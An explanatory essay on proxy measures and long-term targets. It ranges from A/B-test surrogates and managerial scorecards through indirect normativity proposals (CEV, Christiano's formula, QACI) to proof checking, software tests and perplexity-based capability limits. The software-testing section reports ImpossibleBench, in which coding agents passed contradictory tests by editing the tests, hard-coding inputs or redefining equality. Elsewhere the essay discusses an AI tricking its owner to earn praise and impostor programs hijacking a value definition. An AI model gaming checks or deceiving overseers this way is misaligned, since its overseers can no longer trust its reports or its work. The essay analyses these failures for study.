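Online platforms have a lot of experience with this problem because the largest run over 10,000 experiments a year, most of which last only a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. In its standard case, a team testing a change to a ranking algorithm has seven days of data on clicks, comments and return visits, and wants to know how many people will use the product daily in six months.

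Most of the experts thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the same metric. When elaborate indices moved, nobody could explain why, so decision-makers stopped trusting them.

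Two months is not long, however, and the workshop's exceptions are important. Reversals were more common when platforms changed how they judged content quality, when games pushed players harder to spend money, and in some price tests. In these cases, a company can get more out of its users now but lose them later. One participant described a case of gaming in which a team finds that users who are active at seven days tend to be active at 60 days, so it starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity at seven days goes up, but it no longer predicts activity at 60 days.

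The experts preferred indices based on past experiments to indices based on ordinary user records. In ordinary records, people with more free time use a product more both this week and next year, so current and later use are correlated even if neither causes the other. Researchers checked several methods that rely on such records against a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora. The methods were often wrong about the long-term effect of advertising, and sometimes even about its direction.

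Past experiments can exaggerate how well short-term effects predict long-term ones. If chance puts more enthusiastic users in one group, that group will show both more clicks and better retention. Sigerson and colleagues point out that if researchers randomly assign people to imaginary treatments, which have no effect, they will still find a strong relationship between short-term and long-term "effects". Researchers can solve this by splitting each experiment's users at random, then measuring the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other. But most platforms have few long experiments to learn from, and teams stop harmful ones early, which leaves less evidence about harm.

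Some predictions of long-term value have succeeded. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to predict customers' revenue over 18 months, and after the first month its estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from the actual effect. Using the index to choose which customers to target worked, but using revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach.

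Recent statistical work tries to relax the assumptions or make their failure easier to see. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases where an unmeasured factor affects both the surrogates and the outcome. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) derives the range of long-term effects that remain possible when surrogacy may not hold. A wide range is less convenient than a single number, but it would have reflected the uncertainty in the Riverside case more honestly. Some companies may now use language models in place of test users. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) notes that this requires two surrogates in a row, because the model's response has to predict a person's response this week, which has to predict the long-term outcome.

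Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Even a few such experiments can show whether an index works, but not in time to help with decisions the company makes while they run.

### When behaviour does not reveal value

After six months, a platform could count exactly how many people still use it, but it couldn't tell from that count whether using it is good for them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with the example of a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who eats nearly all of them may want the host to refill the bowl or to take it away, and the host can't tell which from the number of crisps eaten.

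In their model a person has two selves. One is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. The other is thoughtful and decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that the impulsive self may take over. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful self's preferences as what the person really wants. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item, such as a video, while the person still wants to watch.
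- W is the value of whatever else they could do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the thoughtful self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to watch another.

A visit has two phases. At first the person gains v − W from each item, and this phase lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then the thoughtful self has had enough, but the person keeps watching for as long as the impulse lasts, which is p/(1 − p) further items on average, and loses W on each. So:

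value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

For example, two apps could both have v = 4 and W = 1, the first with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 and the second with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8. People would watch an average of six items per visit on both, but a visit to the first would be worth 14 and a visit to the second would be worth 2. Swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of visit lengths unchanged, so a company could not tell from visit lengths which app it was running, however many visits it recorded.

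If the second app's designers raise p, visits get longer but less valuable. At p = 6/7, people watch eight items and gain nothing on balance. Beyond that point, the thoughtful self stops opening the app, and use suddenly falls to zero. A designer who maximised visit length would therefore move towards the point where visits are worthless. The company in this model wants its users to be happy and assumes that their behaviour reflects what they want.

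Other kinds of data can distinguish the two apps. If the company asks people after each visit whether it was worth their time, satisfaction keeps rising with visit length on the first app but eventually falls on the second. The company can also count how many people open the app, since the thoughtful self decides whether to open it. Or it can insert a suggested break, when people who still want to watch will carry on and people who were only watching on impulse will tend to leave. Each of these methods works because the designers have a theory about which self drives the response. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that conclusions from design changes like the break "cannot be inferred from data alone".

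The model assumes that the thoughtful self's preferences should take priority, which is a value judgement. Someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos and feels guilty the next day might reasonably say that the guilt is the mistake. Measuring either self would not settle whether they are right, and that has to be settled before anyone can compute long-term value for that person.

### One objective or many measures?

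Company managers also need to act before long-term results arrive. Partly for this reason, Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced the balanced scorecard in 1992, which adds measures of customers, internal processes and learning to the financial ones. They argued that profits reflect past decisions, while staff skills, customer satisfaction and similar factors drive future profits. The added measures are surrogates, and Kaplan and Norton wanted managers to spell out how each one was supposed to lead to financial results.

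The economist Michael Jensen objected in 2001 that such a scorecard gives no overall score. Suppose a plan would raise this year's profit by $5 million but lower customer satisfaction by four points. Without an exchange rate between the two measures, a manager can justify either accepting or rejecting the plan, and nobody can say afterwards whether the manager did well. Jensen thought scorecards could help managers understand their business but should not determine their pay. He wanted every company to have one objective, "to maximize the long-run total value of the firm" (quoted in the textbook chapter *Is Shareholder Value Maximization the Right Objective?*). Customers and employees would still matter, because a firm that mistreats them loses value. Another chapter, *Resolving the Conflict*, records that Jensen made an exception for monopolies and for harm to outsiders, such as pollution,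 where a firm's value and society's interests can diverge.

Jensen was right that someone has to decide how much of one measure is worth giving up for another. The surrogate index is one way to do this, by weighting each measure according to how well it predicts the long-term outcome. But few companies have enough history to estimate those weights, and a new strategy may change them. Jensen's objective of maximising long-run value doesn't provide the weights either, so a manager who sincerely pursues it still has to guess whether four points of satisfaction are worth more than $5 million.

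Paying managers in shares doesn't fully solve this problem, because the share price is only investors' daily estimate of the firm's long-run value, based on what they can see. For example, a manager might cancel $10 million of research that would have earned the firm $30 million. This would leave the firm $20 million worse off but raise this year's profit by $10 million. If investors thought the increase was permanent and valued the firm at 15 times its profits, its market value would rise by $150 million.

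Investors may suspect that managers inflate current profits, but that doesn't remove the incentive. In a 1989 model by Jeremy Stein, investors expect the inflation and discount profits accordingly, so a manager who refuses to inflate them makes the firm look worse than it is. Managers do seem to be tempted. In a survey of more than 400 executives published in 2005 by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, over three-quarters said they would give up some economic value for smoother earnings.

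Jensen's objective was long-run value, not today's share price, and none of this refutes that choice. But it weakens his case against the scorecard, because long-run value also needs a proxy before a company can use it to set pay. Making managers hold their shares for longer helps, since the cost of cancelled research has more time to show up in the results. But when they finally sell, the price will still depend on what investors expect.

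## Can a definition point to human judgement instead of spelling it out?

A definition could refer to people's judgement, since they can often recognise a good web page without being able to define one. For example, a page might count as good if its readers would call it good after a week of checking and thinking. Whoever writes the definition still has to specify whose judgement counts and under what conditions.

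AI safety researchers call this strategy *indirect normativity*. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on the term describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) uses this example to distinguish a person's decision (box A) from their *volition* (box B). Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, and he will regret getting box A.

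Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the volition of humankind, or "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were more like the people we wish we were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his decision once the hatred faded. His volition then doesn't include killing Steve.

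A full definition of people's wishes would make proxies unnecessary, as blogospheroid hoped, but Yudkowsky's proposal names that goal without defining it. He pointed out that someone could give the same name to a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from its waving leaves. He described the real procedure only as "something complicated", and he expected people to teach it to an AI because he thought writing it as an ordinary program was hopeless. His proposal therefore doesn't meet the first requirement of a computable definition, which is to state the target exactly.

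He did suggest three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is high when a person's wishes could develop in many different ways. *Muddle* is high when the wishes contradict each other, as with someone who would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if they weren't. *Distance* is high when the person today would find the result hard to understand.

The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, taking into account how strong and clear those wishes are as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI could also need less certainty about our extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it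 probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the extrapolation were too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

### Christiano's formula

In April 2012 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published *A formalization of indirect normativity*, which tried to turn this kind of idea into mathematics. Two accounts describe how it works: *Superintelligence 21*, a reading group's notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and a blog essay, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*. The steps are:

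1. Researchers collect detailed data about a real person's brain. The formula picks out the simplest system that would match those data, which is roughly the shortest program that reproduces them. This program stands in for the person.
2. The formula places this simulated person in a virtual environment with vast computing power and the ability to make copies of themselves. They can spend centuries thinking about what is good.
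3. The person reports a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The AI's goal is to maximise that function.

If D is the brain data, M(D) is the simplest program that reproduces them and E is the environment, then:

U = the utility function that M(D) reports after deliberating in E

This is much closer to an exact statement than Yudkowsky's proposal. Once someone has fixed the data, the environment and a programming language for measuring simplicity, U is fully defined, even if nobody knows what it is. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute.

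The formula does less well on the other two demands. The first step, as described above, is uncomputable because it requires finding the shortest program. A time limit on the candidate programs would solve this, and Christiano did aim for code that would eventually return an answer. But nobody could run that code in practice, because there are about 10^301 candidate programs that are 1,000 bits long, and a model of a brain would surely need far more bits.

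The AI might not have to run the code, though. Nobody can count the primes below 2^(2^100) one by one, but the prime number theorem gives an estimate that is accurate to about one part in 10^30. An AI might likewise be able to estimate U by reasoning about it and by observing or questioning living people. For example, it might conclude fairly early that someone who had thought about ethics for centuries would still oppose torture. But unlike the estimate of the primes, a prediction of someone's moral philosophy has no proven limit on its error.

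### What the simplest program might be

A program could reproduce all the recorded data without being a good model of the person. For example, a crude approximation that fits an hour of recorded brain activity might be shorter than a faithful model but go wrong in the second hour, let alone after centuries. Longer recordings would help, because an approximation would have to capture more of how the brain works to fit them.

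Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes how simulated beings could manipulate the *Solomonoff prior*, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some short programs simulate whole universes, since simple rules can produce very complex patterns, as in Conway's Game of Life. Such a universe might contain intelligent beings who realise that someone elsewhere is using the prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe produce the recorded data exactly, followed by whatever served their own ends. If Christiano's formula picked out such a program, an impostor would report the utility function in place of the intended person.

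*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* replies that this prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone else using it. It is therefore unclear how they could search for places where people rely on it. Another sceptic had argued that if the prior gives such simulations serious weight, we should too, in which case the beings' influence isn't really an attack. That sceptic later partly changed their mind, as described in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. The dispute is about idealised calculations, and no experiment bears on it directly. The crude approximation is a more ordinary danger, which could arise without any scheming.

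Designers could guard against both by requiring a model built from simulated neurons, but then they would have to choose what else to simulate. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people may be less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of what makes people care about others. So a seemingly technical choice about what to simulate could change the person's ethical conclusions.

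### Whose deliberation, and for how long?

The same essay asks whose brain the formula should model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Its author suspects that each choice could strongly affect the result. If so, the formula replaces "what is right and wrong?", which people have thought about for thousands of years, with questions such as "how long do we run the simulation?", about which they have few intuitions.

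The person might also change for the worse. Someone who spends centuries with only copies of themselves for company might become wise, or become obsessed with a bad idea that all the copies find convincing. Either way, they would confidently report a utility function. One proposed remedy is to let the person deliberate until their conclusions stop changing. That helps determine how long to wait, but an obsession can also be stable, and two people might settle on different answers.

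This matters less if everyone would come to hold the same values. The essay's author thinks it possible that anyone with worse values would eventually recognise the best ones and move towards them, but considers this too uncertain to bet the future on. The author prefers Yudkowsky's proposal to Christiano's because it consults more people.

Consulting everyone protects against one person's odd conclusions, but it leaves more questions unanswered. If extrapolated people split evenly on how much animal suffering to accept in exchange for cheaper food, Yudkowsky's AI would leave the matter alone. That might be a sensible policy for a powerful AI, but a search engine has to put some page first, so it would need another rule for queries where its ideal readers disagreed.

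People rely on real judges and juries even though they also differ from one another, but courts can overturn their verdicts on appeal. An AI that maximised one simulated person's utility function would need a similar way for living people to correct it, which the formula doesn't provide.

### Acting on an estimate

An AI that can't compute U has to act on an estimate of it. That estimate is a proxy, so Goodhart's curse applies. Suppose an AI considers a million plans and correctly predicts the person's verdict on all but 100, which it wrongly expects the person to love. Those 100 may be the plans it rates most highly.

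Even so, the definition can remove one important reason for gaming. *Superintelligence 21* compares two AI systems whose owner calls some of their actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner whose goal is to hear the word as often as possible gains by tricking its owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else, which is its actual goal. It gains nothing by tricking its owner, because that would only make the evidence less informative.

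A search engine that treated links as clues to quality would similarly have no reason to create links itself, and it would discount links it had identified as bought. It could still misread an undetected link farm. The advantage also depends on the AI having the right model of what the clues mean. In a comment on the notes, one reader objected that training can't ensure this, because a machine could fit its examples equally well by learning to obtain the word "friendly" by any means.

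Christiano later described two concerns about the 2012 formula. An AI might be able to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The hypothetical people in the formula might also reach bad conclusions because they would live very differently from real people.

Some of his other proposals rely on judgements that are easier to predict. The reading group's notes quote one in which an AI called Arthur takes whichever action a person called Hugh would rate most highly if he considered it at length. Arthur can ask Hugh for some of these ratings, whereas nobody can interview a person who has thought for centuries. But Arthur is limited by what Hugh can recognise. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones are available.

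Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a program that answers questions by predicting what a person would say. It consults the person on a random 1% of questions and relies on its prediction for the rest. With 1,000 questions a day, the person would answer about ten. Because the program can't tell in advance which questions it will have to ask the person, it can't predict accurately only on those. But a perfect predictor would also reproduce the person's mistakes, and to correct them it would need to know which answers were wrong.

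### Telling wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a program could not learn what a person wants from behaviour alone, even if it knew exactly what the person would do in every situation. They divide a person into two parts. The *reward function* scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants to take it. The *planner* turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

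Suppose Mia has coffee every morning, tea when there is no coffee, and water when there is neither. Here are two explanations:

| | Coffee | Tea | Water | How Mia chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Takes the available drink she values most |
| Hypothesis 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | Takes the available drink she values least |

Under the second hypothesis, Mia dislikes coffee and always gets her choice exactly wrong. Both hypotheses predict every choice with certainty, so by Bayes' rule:

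P(hypothesis 1, given her choices) / P(hypothesis 2, given her choices) = P(hypothesis 1) / P(hypothesis 2)

After 10,000 mornings, the odds are the same as they were at the start. A robot built to please Mia would bring her coffee under the first hypothesis and water under the second.

Occam's razor, the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, favours the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the explanation. This hardly helps with Mia, because the second hypothesis is the first with two minus signs added. If the minus signs make the program two bits longer, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting probability, the odds are only 4 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, however long the robot watches.

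Occam's razor can also favour the wrong explanation. Suppose Mia oversleeps every Monday and misses breakfast. Her friends would say that she wants breakfast but is bad at getting up. A program could instead output the explanation that she always wants to do what she does, including missing breakfast on Mondays, or that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does.

These odd explanations are almost as short as possible. Any planner and reward function that fit Mia must together generate her behaviour, so they can't be much simpler than a description of it. The odd explanations add only a line or two of code to such a description. Her friends' explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, so it is probably longer. If we prefer simpler explanations, we will therefore tend to conclude that Mia never makes mistakes or has no wishes.

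The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the gap between what an AI achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the greatest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the theorem. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the friends' explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, a term with no agreed definition. But someone would already need to know the right answer to invent a language that favours it.

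Asking Mia doesn't solve the problem, because what she says is also behaviour. If she says she hates missing breakfast, a program could infer that she likes saying so.

People solve this problem all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Their paper recommends building simple assumptions of this kind into the program. Assuming that people don't systematically choose what they like least would rule out the second hypothesis about Mia. Assuming that regret usually indicates a mistake would explain her Mondays. Yudkowsky relied on a similar assumption when he said that Fred really wanted box B.

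Such modest assumptions may be enough in the breakfast example, but they are less secure when someone regrets an evening of silly videos, because the regret itself may be the mistake. In Christiano's formula, the program instead only has to predict what the simulated person would say, and that person decides which of their own wishes were mistakes. This assumes that the chosen conditions would make someone good at deciding this.

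### Later formal proposals

*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines a proposal that starts with mathematical models of the world and of the adult human brains in it. It assigns each brain a rational utility function and combines these using a *social welfare function*, a rule that turns many people's utilities into a single score. Assigning the utility functions requires a way to separate wants from mistakes, and someone must choose the social welfare function. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 each. Adding the utilities favours the first policy by 11 to 10, but a rule that maximises the lower utility favours the second.

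Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI) is closer to Christiano's formula. A real person receives a question as a computer file and later saves an answer as another file. The interval between the two might be a day. The definition refers to the answer the person would have saved if the question file had contained something else. An answer can include a new question for another interval, so a chain of one-day answers could stand in for a much longer deliberation. Leake and Persson, working at the AI alignment organisation Orthogonal, wrote out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* and believed they had filled in most of the critical details.

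The formula has to locate two pieces of data instead of a mind or a concept. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* argues that this is easier than defining even a simple-sounding goal, such as maximising diamonds, in a way that would still work if the AI's understanding of physics changed. The drawback is that the AI would pursue whatever the person who answered the questions wanted, even if that was to maximise diamonds.

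Locating the files is still difficult. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes a function that splits a possible world into a piece of data and everything else. The function should then be able to replace that data with different data, and find the corresponding data in other possible worlds. According to the sketch, it would usually return "garbage" in other worlds, but the hope is that the cases where it works would outweigh the noise. That is plausible if the failures are unrelated. If many of them point to the same wrong file, such as a backup that stays the same whatever the question, they could outweigh the right answers.

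A long chain of answers could also drift from its purpose. If each day's answer has a 99.9% chance of keeping to that purpose, a chain of 1,000 days has only about a 37% chance of finishing without a slip. Comparing several chains would catch some careless errors, but it would miss any blind spot the person has every day.

Some critics object to formal goals because they themselves don't use mathematics to think about right and wrong, and they doubt that an AI could learn to be good that way. This objection is weaker against QACI, where the mathematics only has to find a person's answers and the person can reason in the ordinary way. But no computer could run the full formula, so nobody can check directly that it finds those answers.

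## Where do computable definitions work, and what do they miss?

Marinos could not think of a target that a program could compute directly. Mathematics has one, the correctness of a proof. In 2026, AI systems working toward that target solved some of the most famous open problems in the field, but correctness is only part of what mathematicians want. Outside mathematics, many exact measures are proxies, and how well they hold up depends largely on how hard they are to fake.

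### How a program checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Every step of a proof has to follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails.

A program can't always compute relevance under Cooper's definition, because it may search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. Checking a proof is easier because the kernel only has to verify the steps someone has already supplied.

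This makes the check unusually resistant to Goodhart's curse. If a human referee wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000, an AI system that submits 10,000 bad proofs will get about ten of them accepted. A kernel without bugs accepts none, no matter how many the system submits or how persuasive they look.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

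### What the kernel does not check

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who forgets these conventions may formalize a different problem from the one they intended. If a statement's conditions contradict each other, for example by requiring a whole number to be both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

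A milder mismatch occurred in November 2025, when Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. The problem asks whether certain sums of powers can make every large enough number. The proof was correct, but it didn't settle a harder version, from a 1996 paper, that excluded small powers such as 1.

The Navier–Stokes proof raised a similar question. It shows that a fluid can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it, which the prize's official wording allows, but not that a fluid can blow up on its own. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of that in November, which Terence Tao described on his blog.

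The kernel also doesn't measure importance. It accepts a proof that 7,001 + 2 = 7,003 just as it accepts one about fluids, so a system that earned a point for every new theorem could earn millions of points by proving sums like this. Mathematicians prevent this by using their judgement to choose which statements to pose.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish who deserves credit for it. A Lean file lists the earlier theorems that a proof uses, but not where the idea came from. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November 2026 a committee of outside experts accepted another of OpenAI's computer-checked proofs, on the quantum theory of the strong nuclear force, but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

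None of this makes the check much less useful, because experts can read a one-page statement and its definitions far more easily than a proof of several hundred pages. The part that still needs human judgement is often small, though it can be much larger when the goal is to write good software.

### Software tests

A software test runs a program on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one. Passing is exactly defined, but the tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs of inputs, and checking them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. If the tests for a sorting program contain only three lists, a program that just stores the three sorted lists will pass.

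Engineers can instead write a specification and prove that the program meets it for every input. This works only if the specification is right. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in ascending order", so a specification for sorting must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measured how often AI coding agents exploit tests. The researchers altered the tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. On one set of tasks, adapted from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Agents variously edited the tests, wrote special cases for the inputs being tested, or redefined "equals" so that a wrong answer would count as a match. Hiding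 the tests from the agents nearly eliminated the cheating.

Contradictory tasks are unusual, so the 76% doesn't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work, and newer models may behave differently. Even when agents don't cheat, tests can miss a lot. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without changes. Common faults included poor documentation, too few new tests and code that would have been hard to maintain.

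### Proxies that are costly to fake

Marinos's more unusual idea was to leave the target undefined and find a proxy that would be impractical to fake. He modeled this on digital signatures. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, Anna publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign the message "4", she divides 4^7 by 33, and the remainder, 16, is her signature. Anyone can check it by dividing 16^3 by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

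A forger who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can quickly work out Anna's secret number. Real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor them on ordinary computers. Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second.

Marinos imagined a proxy for which faking would be an *NP-complete* problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists (the claim that P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

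Even a proof would not make a proxy safe, because NP-completeness concerns a problem's worst cases and a forger faces typical ones. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built an encryption system on the NP-complete problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. Their lists needed a hidden pattern to let the intended reader decode the message. Adi Shamir used that pattern to break the basic system in 1982, without making the general problem any easier to solve.

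In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger assumption about worst cases, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n, at least as fast as c^n for some fixed c above 1. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. The new algorithms' worst-case running time grows more slowly than c^n for every c above 1. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, discusses the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

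Arguments that a proxy is hard to fake because 3-SAT takes exponential time therefore no longer work. But an algorithm that takes less than exponential time can still be far too slow for a forger. If the time grew as 2^√n, a problem with 1,000 variables would take about three billion steps, which a laptop can manage, but one with 16,000 variables would take about 10^38, which no computer can. A designer could respond by using larger problems. Cryptographers already do this with RSA because they have long known how to factor numbers in less than exponential time. P versus NP is still open, and so is the question of which problems are hard in typical cases.

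A proxy also fails if there is an easier way to produce the same signal. A thief who copies Anna's secret key can sign anything without factoring a number, and a fraudster can get her signature by persuading her to sign a document she hasn't read. A new mathematical method can also make forgery easier. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, though the companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. *AI #197* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes joint statements in which US agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

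The main difficulty for search engines is finding a calculation that is easy for someone who writes a good page and hard for someone who writes a bad one. Nobody has found such a calculation. A search engine could make every site solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, as Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed for email senders in 1992, but a spammer with a network of hijacked computers would solve it more easily than an honest author with one laptop.

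### Perplexity as a yardstick for AI

Late in 2026 the leading AI companies argued about another exact measure, this time for how capable a language model is. A model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it hasn't seen. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Then:

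log-perplexity = average of −log₂(probability) = (1 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 2

perplexity = 2² = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower score. Companies usually report the logarithm of this score, called pretraining loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued on 22 November that developers should compare their models this way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes training a good predictor as the main source of a model's intelligence, which other methods then harness. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did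 not say where the first limit should be.

A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

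Perplexity doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training. It might also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. OpenAI published log-perplexities for 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI's best unreleased model scored 0.732 in November. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent rate, the score would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about eleven weeks.

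He doesn't know what those capabilities will be, though. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The score measures prediction exactly, but researchers have to discover afterwards how it relates to what a model can do.

### What perplexity misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised pretraining loss as a research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. The first is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successfully solving problems and carrying out tasks.

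The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 set out the figures behind this argument in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
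| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

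A defender of the limit could reply that GPT-4.5 might have overtaken o3 if OpenAI had given it the same later training. On that view, perplexity measures a model's potential, and a limit would still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of the slowdown using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a margin of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a limit could at most halve the pace. The actual effect might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

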